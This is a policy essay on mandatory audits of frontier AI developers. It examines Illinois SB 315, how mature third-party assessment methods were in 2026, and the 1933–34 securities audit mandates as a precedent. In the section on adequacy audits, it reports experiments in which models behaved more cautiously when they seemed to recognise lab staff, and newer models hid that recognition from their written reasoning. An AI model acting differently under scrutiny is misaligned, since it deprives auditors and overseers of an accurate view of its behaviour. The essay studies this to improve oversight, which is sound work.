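Some of the difficulties are also hard to solve just by allowing more time. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that evaluators struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, despite a large amount of research and guidance, and that people agree little about which risks are most important or how they might arise. A deadline could bring more money and attention to these questions, but it can't guarantee that they will be answered in time.

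Defenders can reply that a compliance audit needs far less than that. Before 2028 an auditor has to hire staff, agree on access to confidential records and learn how each developer approves its releases, while developers have to organise their records. These are ordinary tasks that people can finish in 18 months, and a known date gives them a reason to begin.

Legislators can also improve a delayed audit clause by assigning preparatory work to be done before it takes effect. SB 1047 did this by directing a state board to establish auditing standards. Illinois legislators could still amend SB 315 to require the state's emergency management agency to publish draft guidance in mid-2027, test it with two audit teams that autumn, and issue a revised version before the audit duty begins. As of December 2026, they have about a year, which is tight but feasible for compliance guidance.

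Those supporting deadlines can slip too. Under the version of the bill in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, California's auditor registry would have opened in January 2027, but the law Newsom signed moved the opening to 2029. If a legislature sets a date for the audits but not for the preparatory work, the gap between the two can grow without anyone voting to widen it.

The objection is therefore a good reason to amend the Illinois law but a weaker reason to reject sunrise clauses, because repealing the date wouldn't assign the work to anyone either.

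### Whether anyone would pull the trigger

A trigger that starts the audit duty when the standard is published has a different weakness. Frontier developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so a body writing standards would want those people on its committees. They would then help decide when their own employers must be audited. Where the committee works by consensus, a few of them could delay publication for years.

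Engineers can delay an audit standard in good faith, believing that it needs another round of testing, and with models changing so quickly they will often be right. A company that preferred to avoid audits would only have to encourage their caution.

Hassabis's proposal offers some protection against this. The board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and the body would eventually create its own tests that developers had not seen. But industry would probably provide most of the money, and developers would help design the early tests. Since there is no deadline for declaring the protocol effective, the independent members could do little if a majority wanted to wait.

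Some developers also have reason to speed up work on a standard, particularly if they already face an audit duty in Illinois. Without a standard, a company can't predict what its auditor will call a material deviation, and two states might accept different kinds of audit. OpenAI has asked for common standards partly to avoid that. A developer that faces no audits until the standard is published has much less reason to hurry.

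A legislature can have one body write the audit standard and another decide when audits start. Under the EU proposal, standards bodies would have written the technical documents and the Commission would have decided when companies had enough support to comply. Legislators can question a public official who makes that decision, and voters or their representatives can replace the official. But officials also face lobbying, and they may prefer to wait because people are more likely to blame them for an audit regime that fails than for one that never starts.

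A latest date is a better protection because it works even if everyone with power over the trigger prefers delay. A later legislature can always vote to extend it, but a sponsor can make that vote harder to win by requiring the responsible agency to report, a year before the deadline, on what work remains and who has failed to do it.

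## How mature frontier AI audit methods are in 2026

NetChoice told Governor Pritzker that nobody could carry out the audits Illinois requires, while the bill's House sponsor said that capable firms already existed. This dispute is largely factual, and outside assessors have done enough work on frontier models to settle part of it. Brundage and colleagues surveyed that work in January 2026. They have an interest in the answer, because the lead author works for an institute devoted to AI verification and several contributors belong to groups that test models for developers. Even so, they say bluntly that the field has a long way to go.

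### Outside assessment at the start of 2026

Frontier AI auditing as Brundage and colleagues define it, with deep access to non-public information, does not yet exist. They write that a growing field of outside assessment is a foundation for it, and they compare current practice with their goal on nine dimensions.

| Dimension | Practice in January 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Standard public reports, with reasons for any redactions |
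| Access | Mostly what any customer gets | Close to what a trusted engineer at the company gets |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical fields |
| Standardisation | Early norms and individually negotiated contracts | Clear professional norms that people have reasons to follow |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots | Constant monitoring, with findings downgraded when systems change |
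| Scope | Mostly what models can do | The whole company, including security and governance |
| Scale | A few developers volunteer | Every frontier developer takes part |
| Independence | Assessors depend on developers' goodwill | Assessors keep their access and income whatever they find |
| Ecosystem maturity | A few specialist groups and government institutes | A range of public and private auditors who coordinate |

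Outside assessors often get only days with a model, and rarely more than a few weeks. They almost never see its training data or internal workings. Some companies have updated a model halfway through an evaluation, invalidating the earlier results, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

The comparison covers assessments of technical systems, but Brundage and colleagues say they know of no established precedents for assessing these companies' risk culture or internal processes. Yet Illinois requires auditors to assess a developer's internal controls in detail. They can borrow methods from financial auditors, who routinely test internal controls, and from conventional security auditors, whom some leading AI developers already hire. An auditor can use these methods to check whether two managers approved each transfer of model weights. It is much less clear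 how an auditor would establish whether safety staff feel able to object to a release.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies and giving them access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. This would provide much of the access that evaluators lack but could weaken their independence. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

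### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call the four steps on their scale AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | When feasible, as of January 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an ordinary interface, plus a few internal documents | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
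| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | A partial view of how models work, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 if large investments began soon | Several million dollars a year |
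| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 on the same condition | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says it tested for biological weapons risks before every release last year. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the documents the developer supplied, interview a few key people and perhaps run some tests on one system. This could expose an obvious gap between the developer's policy and its paperwork. If the paperwork looked right but staff had not done what it described, the auditor would probably miss the problem.

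At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests, inspect release checklists and interview staff in several departments about how they really make decisions. The auditor would also check that the tested model was the one customers were using. These checks could reveal sloppy work or show that the company reported only its best results. But the auditor would still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a hidden model could escape notice.

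AAL-3 is designed to catch most concealment. Auditors would account for the company's use of computing power, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 is for cases in which the auditor must assume that a well-resourced company will cheat whenever it can, and it is more like arms control inspection than accounting.

Critics of the Illinois mandate can draw a strong argument from this scale, because the clause seems to call for reasonable assurance, which is more than AAL-1 provides. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1, and they acknowledge that some other fields would not call such work an audit. One of the few examples they accept is a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

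However, the scale mainly measures confidence in conclusions about a company's risks. An auditor can already be highly confident about narrow questions, such as whether a developer met a publication deadline. AAL-2 is probably the closest match for the Illinois audit as a whole. The proposal's sample AAL-2 conclusions include a compliance finding that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model.

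Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if people invested in protecting confidential information and standardising methods. The standardisation does not appear to have happened on time. In September Krywko found no standard for a rigorous audit, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described evaluators working without a uniform set of rules. Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so the mandate could still be workable even if AAL-2 becomes feasible more than a year later than forecast.

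### What developers ask outsiders to do

Developers describe outside assessment from the buyer's side in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by their industry body. The forum gives outside assessors three functions:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, review how it designed them, or examine its reasoning from the results to a conclusion about safety.
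- **Robustness** assessments use methods the assessor chooses, including attempts to get past safeguards in the way an attacker would.
- **Supplementation** provides expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks, for example in classified subjects.

Confirmation is the closest to auditing. Its simplest form is a compliance check, in which the assessor checks whether the company's tests met its internal requirements. In an adequacy audit, the assessor judges whether the results justify releasing the model. Supplementation hardly counts as auditing, because the outsider helps do the company's work. A firm that designed a developer's biology test, for example, would be reviewing its own work if it later audited that test.

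The Frontier Model Forum said in August 2025 that there were no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so assessors designed their studies differently and their results were hard to compare. It also said that few organisations could do rigorous, secure assessments. Both statements support the critics, and they come from the industry that would be audited. But the forum expressly excluded regulatory compliance assessments from its report, so its remarks are much better evidence about testing models than about the audits Illinois requires.

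### Standards that auditors can already use

AI auditing already has some standards. Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage the risks of AI. An organisation can hire a certification body to audit it against those requirements. A companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence and conduct of the certification bodies.

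Together with older rules for certification audits, these standards provide criteria, a method and rules on who may audit. But they are much broader than frontier safety, and a bank that uses a chatbot could seek the same certificate as OpenAI. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its risks and choose controls, but it doesn't set how dangerous a model's abilities may become before the developer needs stronger safeguards.

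An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is decent evidence that a developer manages AI risk in an orderly way, but weak evidence that its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. An Illinois auditor could start from the certification work when assessing internal controls, but would still need to check whether the developer keeps the promises in its framework.

NIST's voluntary risk management framework and its 2024 supplement on generative AI consist mostly of suggested outcomes and actions. An auditor can use them to decide what to ask about, but they are not requirements that a company can pass or fail.

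Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. Eight research and evaluation groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, the forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose who did an evaluation, what they examined, any limits on their access or freedom to publish, and any conflicts of interest. It also bars pay that depends on the result. These rules would make a poor evaluation easier to recognise, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough to support a conclusion.

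Academic researchers are working on the missing procedures. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype assessment method and sets five requirements. A method should assess both the process of building a system and its results, cover all the system's stages, come with clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and be backed by evidence that it is usable and effective. The last requirement would be the hardest for frontier auditing to meet, because so few audits have taken place.

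Publications from autumn 2026 suggest that rules on who may audit remain unsettled. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) had already called AI assurance in general fragmented and largely ad hoc.

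### When a promise can serve as an audit criterion

Accountants have a test for whether an auditor has something definite to measure against. Under PCAOB's attestation standard, *AT Section 101*, criteria must be suitable, which means that they have four attributes:

- They are objective, so they don't favour a particular result.
- They are measurable, so different practitioners can apply them reasonably consistently.
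- They are complete enough that they don't omit anything that would change the conclusion.
- They are relevant to the subject.

Readers must also have access to the criteria. If an expert body wrote the criteria and consulted the public, a practitioner can ordinarily treat them as suitable. A company may write its own, but then the practitioner must judge whether they are suitable. The attestation standards therefore allow an audit against a developer's own framework if the framework is precise enough. Three promises from real frameworks show how much that precision can vary.

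In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to getting board approval for any change to the policy and to updating the public version before the change took effect. An auditor could check this from board minutes and dated copies of the policy, and two auditors would almost certainly reach the same conclusion. However, keeping this commitment does little by itself to make a model safer.

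The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is harder to audit. If a model reached the company's "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI had to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. An auditor could easily confirm that the responsible people had reviewed and approved the safeguards. To judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, the auditor would need experts in the relevant danger, such as biologists, and those experts might disagree.

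An auditor could report only that OpenAI made the required decision through the required process, which would check compliance without judging whether the safeguards are adequate. That is defensible, but the auditor should state this limit clearly in the report, or readers will assume that the auditor endorsed the safeguards. Alternatively, the auditor could bring in experts and give an opinion on whether the safeguards are sufficient, but would then need a further standard for what "sufficiently" means.

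The third promise, which the NYU Stern center quoted, cannot be broken because it says only that a laboratory "may also solicit external expert input". Better testing methods would not make it a suitable criterion, so the laboratory would have to rewrite it, for example by committing to consult two outside biologists before each release and record their advice.

Nobody seems to have counted how many promises in current frameworks fall into each group. Brundage and colleagues say outsiders have done little verification partly because companies have not made claims specific enough to verify, and that claims about how well safeguards work are often vague. The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing its law. Regulators could improve this part of the standards fairly quickly,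 since asking for more precise promises requires no scientific breakthrough.

### Why adequacy is harder to audit

An auditor judging whether safeguards are adequate has to predict whether they would prevent harm in situations that have not happened yet. Much of the evidence comes from model evaluations, which have several weaknesses.

A test stops measuring improvement once a model answers every question correctly. Suppose a developer uses 50 questions to measure whether a model could help make a biological weapon. If last year's model answered 20 correctly and this year's answers all 50, the developer knows that the model has improved but not how far its ability extends beyond the test. The Frontier Model Forum says reviewers look for tests that are too easy to give a warning and tests that are so hard they miss dangerous abilities a model already has.

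A test may also measure the wrong thing. A model that knows a lot about pathogens may not be able to guide someone through making a weapon. In cybersecurity, evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find hidden information by breaking into a practice system. Success could show that the model can attack real systems, or only that it is good at puzzles.

Even a well-designed test gives stronger evidence of danger than of safety. Getting a model to produce working attack code shows that it is dangerous, but if one tester fails, someone more skilled might still succeed. Brundage and colleagues write that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. An auditor judging whether safeguards are adequate usually needs an upper bound, because the question is whether anyone could get past them.

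Models may also behave differently when someone tests them. In Transluce's experiments, models answered users who appeared to be lab employees more cautiously, and reasoned longer and more critically. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko that this was no longer visible in newer models, so an auditor would find the effect harder to detect.

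Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't appear to expect scrutiny. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor could reasonably do both, since ordinary conversations show how a model behaves with its users and deliberate tests check for rare dangers. Testing still has value despite the small effects that Transluce found, which matter most when a result is close to the threshold at which a developer has to add safeguards.

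Test results also depend on the set-up. The Frontier Model Forum reports that small changes to a prompt can change results in surprising ways, and that frontier models may answer differently even when the tester changes nothing. To repeat a developer's test, an assessor needs almost the same version of the model and full records of the original procedure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that evaluators can use results to learn much about settings they did not test.

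Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a complete product, and then to several AI systems working together, adds sources of variation. An assessor may correctly find that a model refuses dangerous requests in a chat window, but the same model might still cause harm once a developer connects it to software tools and lets it work alone for hours.

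Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor draws a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier model that staff use internally.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
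- The public service is well protected, but the servers that store the model's weights are not.

A compliance auditor can also make these errors. For example, finding that staff tested one model before release doesn't show that they tested the others. But the auditor can deal with this mostly by getting a complete list of releases and sampling from it. An adequacy auditor, by contrast, has to understand how all the parts interact.

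Compliance audits still face some of the limits of evaluation. If a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses a capability threshold, an auditor must decide whether a low test score reflects the model's limited ability or inadequate testing. A developer that made only a token effort to draw out the model's abilities could record a low score and avoid the safeguards. The auditor may need specialist help to recognise this, although judging whether the developer tested seriously is easier than proving that a model is safe.

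Better measurement also cannot give adequacy audits the agreed target they lack. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm.

Audits also differ in the expertise they require. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs people whose skills match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. That seems excessive for an audit of publication dates and signed approvals. It is a sensible aim for judging whether a model's safeguards would hold, but few outside groups could meet it today.

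The three layers of audit standards are therefore at different stages for the two kinds of audit:

| Layer | Compliance audit | Adequacy audit |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | **Partial.** Legal deadlines and precise promises are suitable, but some promises in frameworks are too vague to audit. | **Missing.** There is no agreed measure of how much protection is enough. |
| Methods | **Exist in general form.** Attestation standards cover planning, evidence and reporting, but not how to judge AI test records. | **Partial.** Assessors can find serious faults, but they cannot reliably show that safeguards are sufficient. |
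| Who may audit | **Partial.** Illinois and California have rules on independence, but frontier auditors have no established credential. | **Partial.** Specialist evaluators exist and California has legislated for a voluntary credential, but there is no established test of whether a team can judge safeguards. |

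## What the audit mandates of 1933 and 1934 did to auditing standards

Financial auditing has all three layers of a mature standard today, but it didn't when Congress made audits compulsory for many American companies in 1933 and 1934. Accountants' main professional body didn't publish a general statement of auditing standards until 1947. People who want mandatory AI audits now can cite this as a mandate that came before its standards, while those who would rather wait can answer that Congress was dealing with an established profession whose members had audited large companies for decades. Both sides have the dates right, so whether the precedent supports acting now depends on what the mandate itself added to auditing standards.

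Accountants were working out both accounting principles and auditing standards in those years, and the two are easy to confuse. Accounting principles cover questions such as how to spread the cost of a machine over its working life, while auditing standards cover questions such as whether to go to the warehouse and count the stock. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978), a history published by the AICPA, found that people in the 1930s often used "accounting" for either. Only the auditing standards are a precedent for the methods that AI auditors lack.

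### Auditing before 1933

American companies bought audits long before federal law required them. Managers raising money from strangers had to persuade them that the accounts were honest, and an outside accountant's signature helped. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 28% of public companies had an audit in 1900, 58% in 1920 and 73% in 1931.

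Some audits were effectively required before Congress acted. From April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange asked all companies applying to list their securities, except some railroads whose books federal inspectors already examined, to promise yearly audits. The exchange was private, but a company that wanted a listing had little choice. But most public companies already had auditors by then, so the exchange's rule can't explain most of the growth in auditing.

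Auditors also had some written guidance. The Federal Reserve published a bulletin on auditing in 1917 and another, *Verification of Financial Statements*, in 1929. The 1929 bulletin included instructions to examine whether a company's internal checks worked. That year, the American Institute of Accountants, the AICPA's forerunner, proposed standard wording for the auditor's statement. The stock exchange later made the 1929 bulletin's scope the minimum for its required audits, but acknowledged that such an audit might not catch an employee who was stealing.

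Nobody outside the exchange had to follow this guidance. Robert Montgomery's auditing textbook first appeared in 1912 and was in its fourth edition by 1933, but Wiesen found no evidence that accountants outside Montgomery's own firm followed it. The three accounting historians he consulted agreed that the framework of modern auditing existed by 1933 but that firms applied it very differently. Two professional bodies were also competing to speak for accountants, which made it harder for either to impose a common method.

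### What the two Acts required

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company offering new securities to the public had to publish financial statements certified by an independent accountant. Before the Act, investors who had not hired the auditor generally had to prove fraud or gross negligence to hold an auditor liable. The Act let them sue over a false statement in the certified accounts. To avoid liability, the auditor had to show that he had investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts were true.

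The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 dealt with companies whose securities already traded on an exchange. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it decide whether those companies' annual reports needed an audit. An SEC release of December 21, 1934 shows that the agency had imposed the requirement by then. The requirement did not apply to companies whose shares traded only over the counter (outside the exchanges), and the SEC exempted railroads.

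Neither Act described how to carry out an audit. Some lawyers later read the Acts as allowing the SEC to write detailed auditing rules, while others noted that Congress had never expressly given it that power. The SEC could certainly prescribe how companies prepared their accounts and decide which auditors counted as independent.

Illinois has likewise mandated audits without specifying the method. But from 1934 a permanent federal agency read the audited accounts and could press the profession when something went wrong. The Illinois law gives no agency that job.

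### Government auditors or private ones

The securities bill before the Senate in 1933 would have had government auditors examine companies. Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, persuaded the Senate Banking and Currency Committee to use private accountants instead. He said that independent accountants already audited 85% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange and that the country had about 15,000 certified public accountants. They knew their clients' businesses, so they could do the work faster and more cheaply than government auditors.

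A senator suggested that the government hire five or six hundred auditors. Carter doubted that they would leave their practices and said Washington would need more buildings to house them. Senator Barkley asked who audited the auditors, and Carter replied, "Our conscience."

The SEC said in 1958 that the committee had considered the question "at length". Wiesen disagrees, and the transcript supports him. Carter had to tell the senators twice about the 85%, and the chairman hurried him along after fewer than eight pages of testimony. The plan was to pay for the government auditors from registration fees, but nobody had worked out what they would examine. Robert Healy was chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, which was going to administer the 1933 Act. When asked what auditors would check, he said he didn't know what they did.

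Witnesses also gave Congress very different figures for the cost of an audit. Carter said the average company paid $500 to $700 a year. A year later George May, the senior partner of Price Waterhouse, said that auditing Standard Oil of New Jersey would cost at least $250,000. The two companies were hardly comparable, but Wiesen thinks the witnesses' aims also influenced their figures. Carter was trying to prevent government audits, so he made private ones sound cheap, while May apparently didn't want Congress to require annual audits at all.

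May also warned that the profession lacked the capacity. Nearly all companies ended their financial year on December 31, and he did not think accountants could handle so many more audits in the months after. The audits went ahead, but the shortage made them worse. In 1940 the SEC complained that firms were hiring large numbers of temporary staff for a short busy season and that this harmed the work.

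Little in this history suggests that Congress waited until it judged auditing mature. Legislators knew that many audits took place but hardly asked how accountants did them. They also heard that standards for licensing accountants varied by state, but they declined to create a federal licence. When Healy spoke in favour of one in 1934, the committee's chairman said they had enough to deal with already.

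### How auditors got written standards

The SEC left auditing methods to the profession for its first few years. In *What Is Expected of the Independent Auditor*, a speech he gave as the SEC's chief accountant, Werntz (1939) said that the agency had made little attempt to prescribe what an auditor had to examine. Its rule only barred auditors from omitting any procedure that independent accountants "would ordinarily employ" in a regular annual audit. The rule therefore didn't require a check that most auditors skipped, even if the check was useful.

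| Date | Event | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1917 and 1929 | The Federal Reserve publishes bulletins on auditing | Auditing methods, as guidance |
| April 1932 | The New York Stock Exchange starts asking companies that apply for listing to promise annual audits | The duty to have an audit |
| May 1933 | Congress passes the Securities Act | The duty to have an audit, and auditors' liability |
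| January 1934 | The accountants' institute and the exchange propose a standard auditor's report | Accounting principles and the wording of reports |
| June 1934 | Congress passes the Securities Exchange Act | The SEC's power to require annual audits |
| December 1938 | The McKesson & Robbins fraud becomes public | A failure of auditing methods |
| October 1939 | The institute issues its first Statement on Auditing Procedure | Auditing methods |
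| December 1940 | The SEC publishes its report on McKesson & Robbins | Auditing methods |
| February 1941 | The SEC requires auditors to say whether they followed generally accepted auditing standards | Auditing standards |
| 1947 and 1948 | The institute publishes a tentative statement of those standards, and its members approve it | Auditing standards |

In March 1935 the SEC tried to learn more about audits by requiring auditors to describe the scope of their work reasonably fully. Werntz said four years later that the rule "has not brought the information expected". Illinois relies on a similar disclosure and risks the same result, because an auditor there could satisfy the requirement with a standard paragraph unless someone reads the reports and objects.

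The SEC did more to regulate who may audit. By 1939 its rules barred a company's officers, directors, employees and partners from serving as its independent auditor. A regulator can write such a rule without knowing much about auditing methods, which may be why the rules on independence came first.

McKesson & Robbins was a drug company whose accounts included stock and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors, from Price Waterhouse, had neither inspected the stock nor written to the supposed customers to confirm what they owed. The SEC found that accountants generally recommended both checks and frequently made them, but that the profession did not require either. Auditors already knew how to catch this fraud, but they needed a rule that made all of them count the stock, even when a client would rather not pay for it.

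The institute supplied one within a year. Its first Statement on Auditing Procedure, issued in October 1939, made both checks a normal part of an audit where they were practicable and reasonable. The SEC's report came more than a year later, but the SEC had already been holding hearings on the fraud, so the institute was under pressure to act, though the SEC had not ordered it to.

From February 1941, auditors had to state in their certificates whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards, although nobody had yet written a general list of them. For about six years, auditors had to infer the standards from bulletins, textbooks, the 1939 statement and what other firms did. The institute's 1947 statement then described the training and independence an auditor needs, how to plan the work and gather evidence, and what the report should contain.

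The Illinois legislature therefore has a respectable precedent for putting the phrase "generally accepted" into law before anyone has written standards specifically for AI. But an auditor in 1941 could learn what was generally accepted by looking at hundreds of other audits. In 2028 an AI auditor will have the accountants' general attestation rules, but almost no common practice for judging a biology test of a model or a log of transfers of its weights.

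### What the Columbia study found

Bourveau and colleagues, a team from Columbia University and Erasmus University Rotterdam, studied companies' annual reports, whereas many accounts of the 1930s rely on the testimony of people with something to gain. They collected reports up to 1940 from two archives, covering 1,528 public companies and 124 auditors, and converted the scans to text. They counted a company as audited if its report contained phrases typical of an auditor's statement. More than half the companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and 9% traded over the counter, where the mandate did not apply.

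| Year | Companies in the sample | Share with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 69 | 28% |
| 1910 | 109 | 42% |
| 1920 | 292 | 58% |
| 1929 | 753 | 69% |
| 1932 | 681 | 76% |
| 1933 | 780 | 80% |
| 1934 | 777 | 84% |
| 1935 | 820 | 85% |
| 1940 | 1,034 | 89% |

On average, the audit rate was about 16 percentage points higher from 1934 onwards than before. But it had been rising for decades, and once the researchers allowed for that trend, the increase shrank to between 4 and 6 points. They also compared companies under the mandate with three groups it should have affected less: over-the-counter companies, transport companies, and companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which already had its own rule. The estimated effects ranged from 3 to 8 points, and none was statistically significant.

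The rate rose a little faster around the Acts, by about 4 points in each of 1933 and 1934, compared with about 1.5 points a year from 1920 to 1932. The new laws may have led some companies to get audited sooner, but the exchange's rule and investors' losses in the 1929 crash could have done the same. The share of previously unaudited companies that hired an auditor had already begun to rise in 1929.

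The team also found that companies favoured auditors that did not depend heavily on one client, had an office nearby and specialised in the client's industry. These preferences were, if anything, slightly stronger before the 1934 Act. Companies that bought audits voluntarily therefore seem to have wanted reasonably independent and competent auditors, which counts against the suspicion that voluntary audits are usually shams.

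The auditors' statements changed much more than the audit rate did. The researchers estimate that they became about 50% longer, and they also became more alike. Only 3% mentioned accounting principles or standards before 1934, compared with 38% from 1934 to 1940, while the share that mentioned the company's financial position fell from 43% to 26%. Many auditors stopped vouching for a company's financial health and said only that its accounts followed accepted principles. The researchers think this may have given investors less assurance.

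Bourveau and colleagues mostly credit the accountants' institute and the stock exchange for these changes. The two bodies had begun discussing a standard report before the 1933 Act and proposed it several months before the 1934 Act. Auditors of over-the-counter companies changed their statements in much the same way, although no mandate covered those clients. But the same large firms audited many companies in both groups, so an auditor who rewrote his statement because of the Acts would probably have used the new wording for all his clients.

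There is little evidence that auditors did more work. They took about as long as before to sign off the accounts, and the number of certified public accountants per company did not rise significantly faster than its earlier trend.

Finally, the researchers looked for a benefit to investors. If compulsory audits made accounts more trustworthy, shares in companies that had to start buying audits should have become more valuable or easier to trade. These shares did not significantly improve on either measure relative to shares in companies that already had audits, though there was weak evidence that they became easier to trade relative to shares in companies that never had one. These comparisons would miss any benefit that the mandate brought to all companies by raising trust in the whole market. The researchers consider such a benefit less likely, partly because shares on the regulated exchanges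 as a whole improved little relative to those traded over the counter.

*Public company auditing around the securities exchange act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2025) stresses that audits spread steadily over several decades and that auditors' services varied a great deal at first. These points are more useful for AI than the older question of whether the SEC was necessary, because a new kind of assurance will probably vary at first too. The paper has appeared in *The Accounting Review* with a new subtitle about assurance on companies' environmental and social reporting.

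The study is good evidence that the mandate did not create the market for company audits, but much weaker evidence about where auditing standards came from. The growing references to accepted principles concern accounting rather than auditing, since an auditor could endorse a company's accounting principles without having counted its stock. The data also stop in 1940, before the SEC's 1941 rule and the profession's 1947 statement. By the study's own account, its evidence mainly concerns the duty to have an audit, because the SEC made little use of its powers over auditing practice in those years.

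### Who deserves the credit

Eighty percent of the companies in the Columbia sample already had auditors in 1933, and Carter could count 15,000 qualified accountants, so the mandate probably didn't build the profession. But the Acts did strengthen auditors who wanted to stand up to their clients. Wiesen quotes accountants of the time who said that auditors in the early 1920s had little authority over misleading accounts and that managers often overruled them on legal advice. After 1933 an auditor could tell a client that both of them might end up in court.

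Others say the profession already existed and Congress gave it a franchise. This account best fits the events of 1933 and 1934. As PCAOB's *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group* point out, a company that wants to raise money from the public doesn't have to hire a lawyer or even an underwriter, but it must hire an independent accountant. Private accountants won that position by arguing against the use of government auditors, and they kept control of their own methods. In return, they took on serious legal risk.

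The franchise reading explains who does the audits, but not why auditors eventually had to count the stock. Accountants had known how to do it for years, and neither competition between firms nor five years of compulsory audits had made it a requirement. The institute acted only after a famous fraud, while a federal agency was questioning its members in public. The Columbia researchers also found that auditors' statements became much more standard after 1938. Scandal and regulatory pressure best explain the change in auditing methods, as opposed to the wording of reports.

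The institute might have tightened its rules after McKesson & Robbins even without the SEC. It had been improving its guidance since 1917, and its members had reputations to protect. But the mandate increased the pressure, because the SEC could claim a direct interest in audits that its own rules required.

Supporters of mandatory AI audits can fairly point out that Congress required audits without waiting for written standards, and that auditors were able to perform them anyway. But demand alone did not produce the standards, because it was already high in 1929 and had risen further by 1938, and those two basic checks were still not compulsory. Critics are right that Congress had an experienced profession to call on. That experience did not ensure good methods, though, so waiting for more voluntary audits of AI developers might not ensure them either.

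Written standards didn't end inaccurate auditing. Williams (2021), in *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation*, says that auditors have repeatedly failed to report accurately on the accounts of companies that trade in American markets, and that many bodies have tried to regulate them. In 2002, after Enron, Congress created the PCAOB to oversee auditors and largely ended the profession's self-regulation. This record gives legislators little reason to expect that an AI audit law would need only one round of standards and no further intervention.

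### Where the comparison with frontier AI holds

Financial and AI auditing are most alike in the relationships between company, auditor and reader. In both fields the company pays its auditor, and the auditor wants readers to expect less from an audit than they do. In February 1933 nine leading accounting firms told the stock exchange that accounts were largely matters of judgement, and that management was mainly responsible for making those judgements. AI auditors will want to say something similar about safety. Their warnings may be accurate, but a legislature should notice that they also protect the auditor.

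| Feature | Company auditing in 1933 | Frontier AI auditing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | About 15,000 certified public accountants | A few specialist groups, with no established credential |
| Companies to audit | 780 in the Columbia sample alone | Roughly five |
| Previous experience | 80% of sample companies had an audit | A few developers volunteer for limited assessments |
| Records | Double-entry books, with matching records at banks and customers | Test results, logs and approvals in no common form |
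| Official follow-up | The SEC, from 1934 | In Illinois, nobody has the job of writing audit standards |

Auditors learn what a standard has to cover by meeting the same problem repeatedly, and there are few frontier AI developers to audit. The Columbia sample included about 650 audited companies in 1934 alone. Five AI audits a year would produce only 70 in fourteen years, about the time between the 1934 Act and the approved auditing standards of 1948. AI auditors would have to learn much more from each audit, for instance by publishing detailed accounts of disputed findings.

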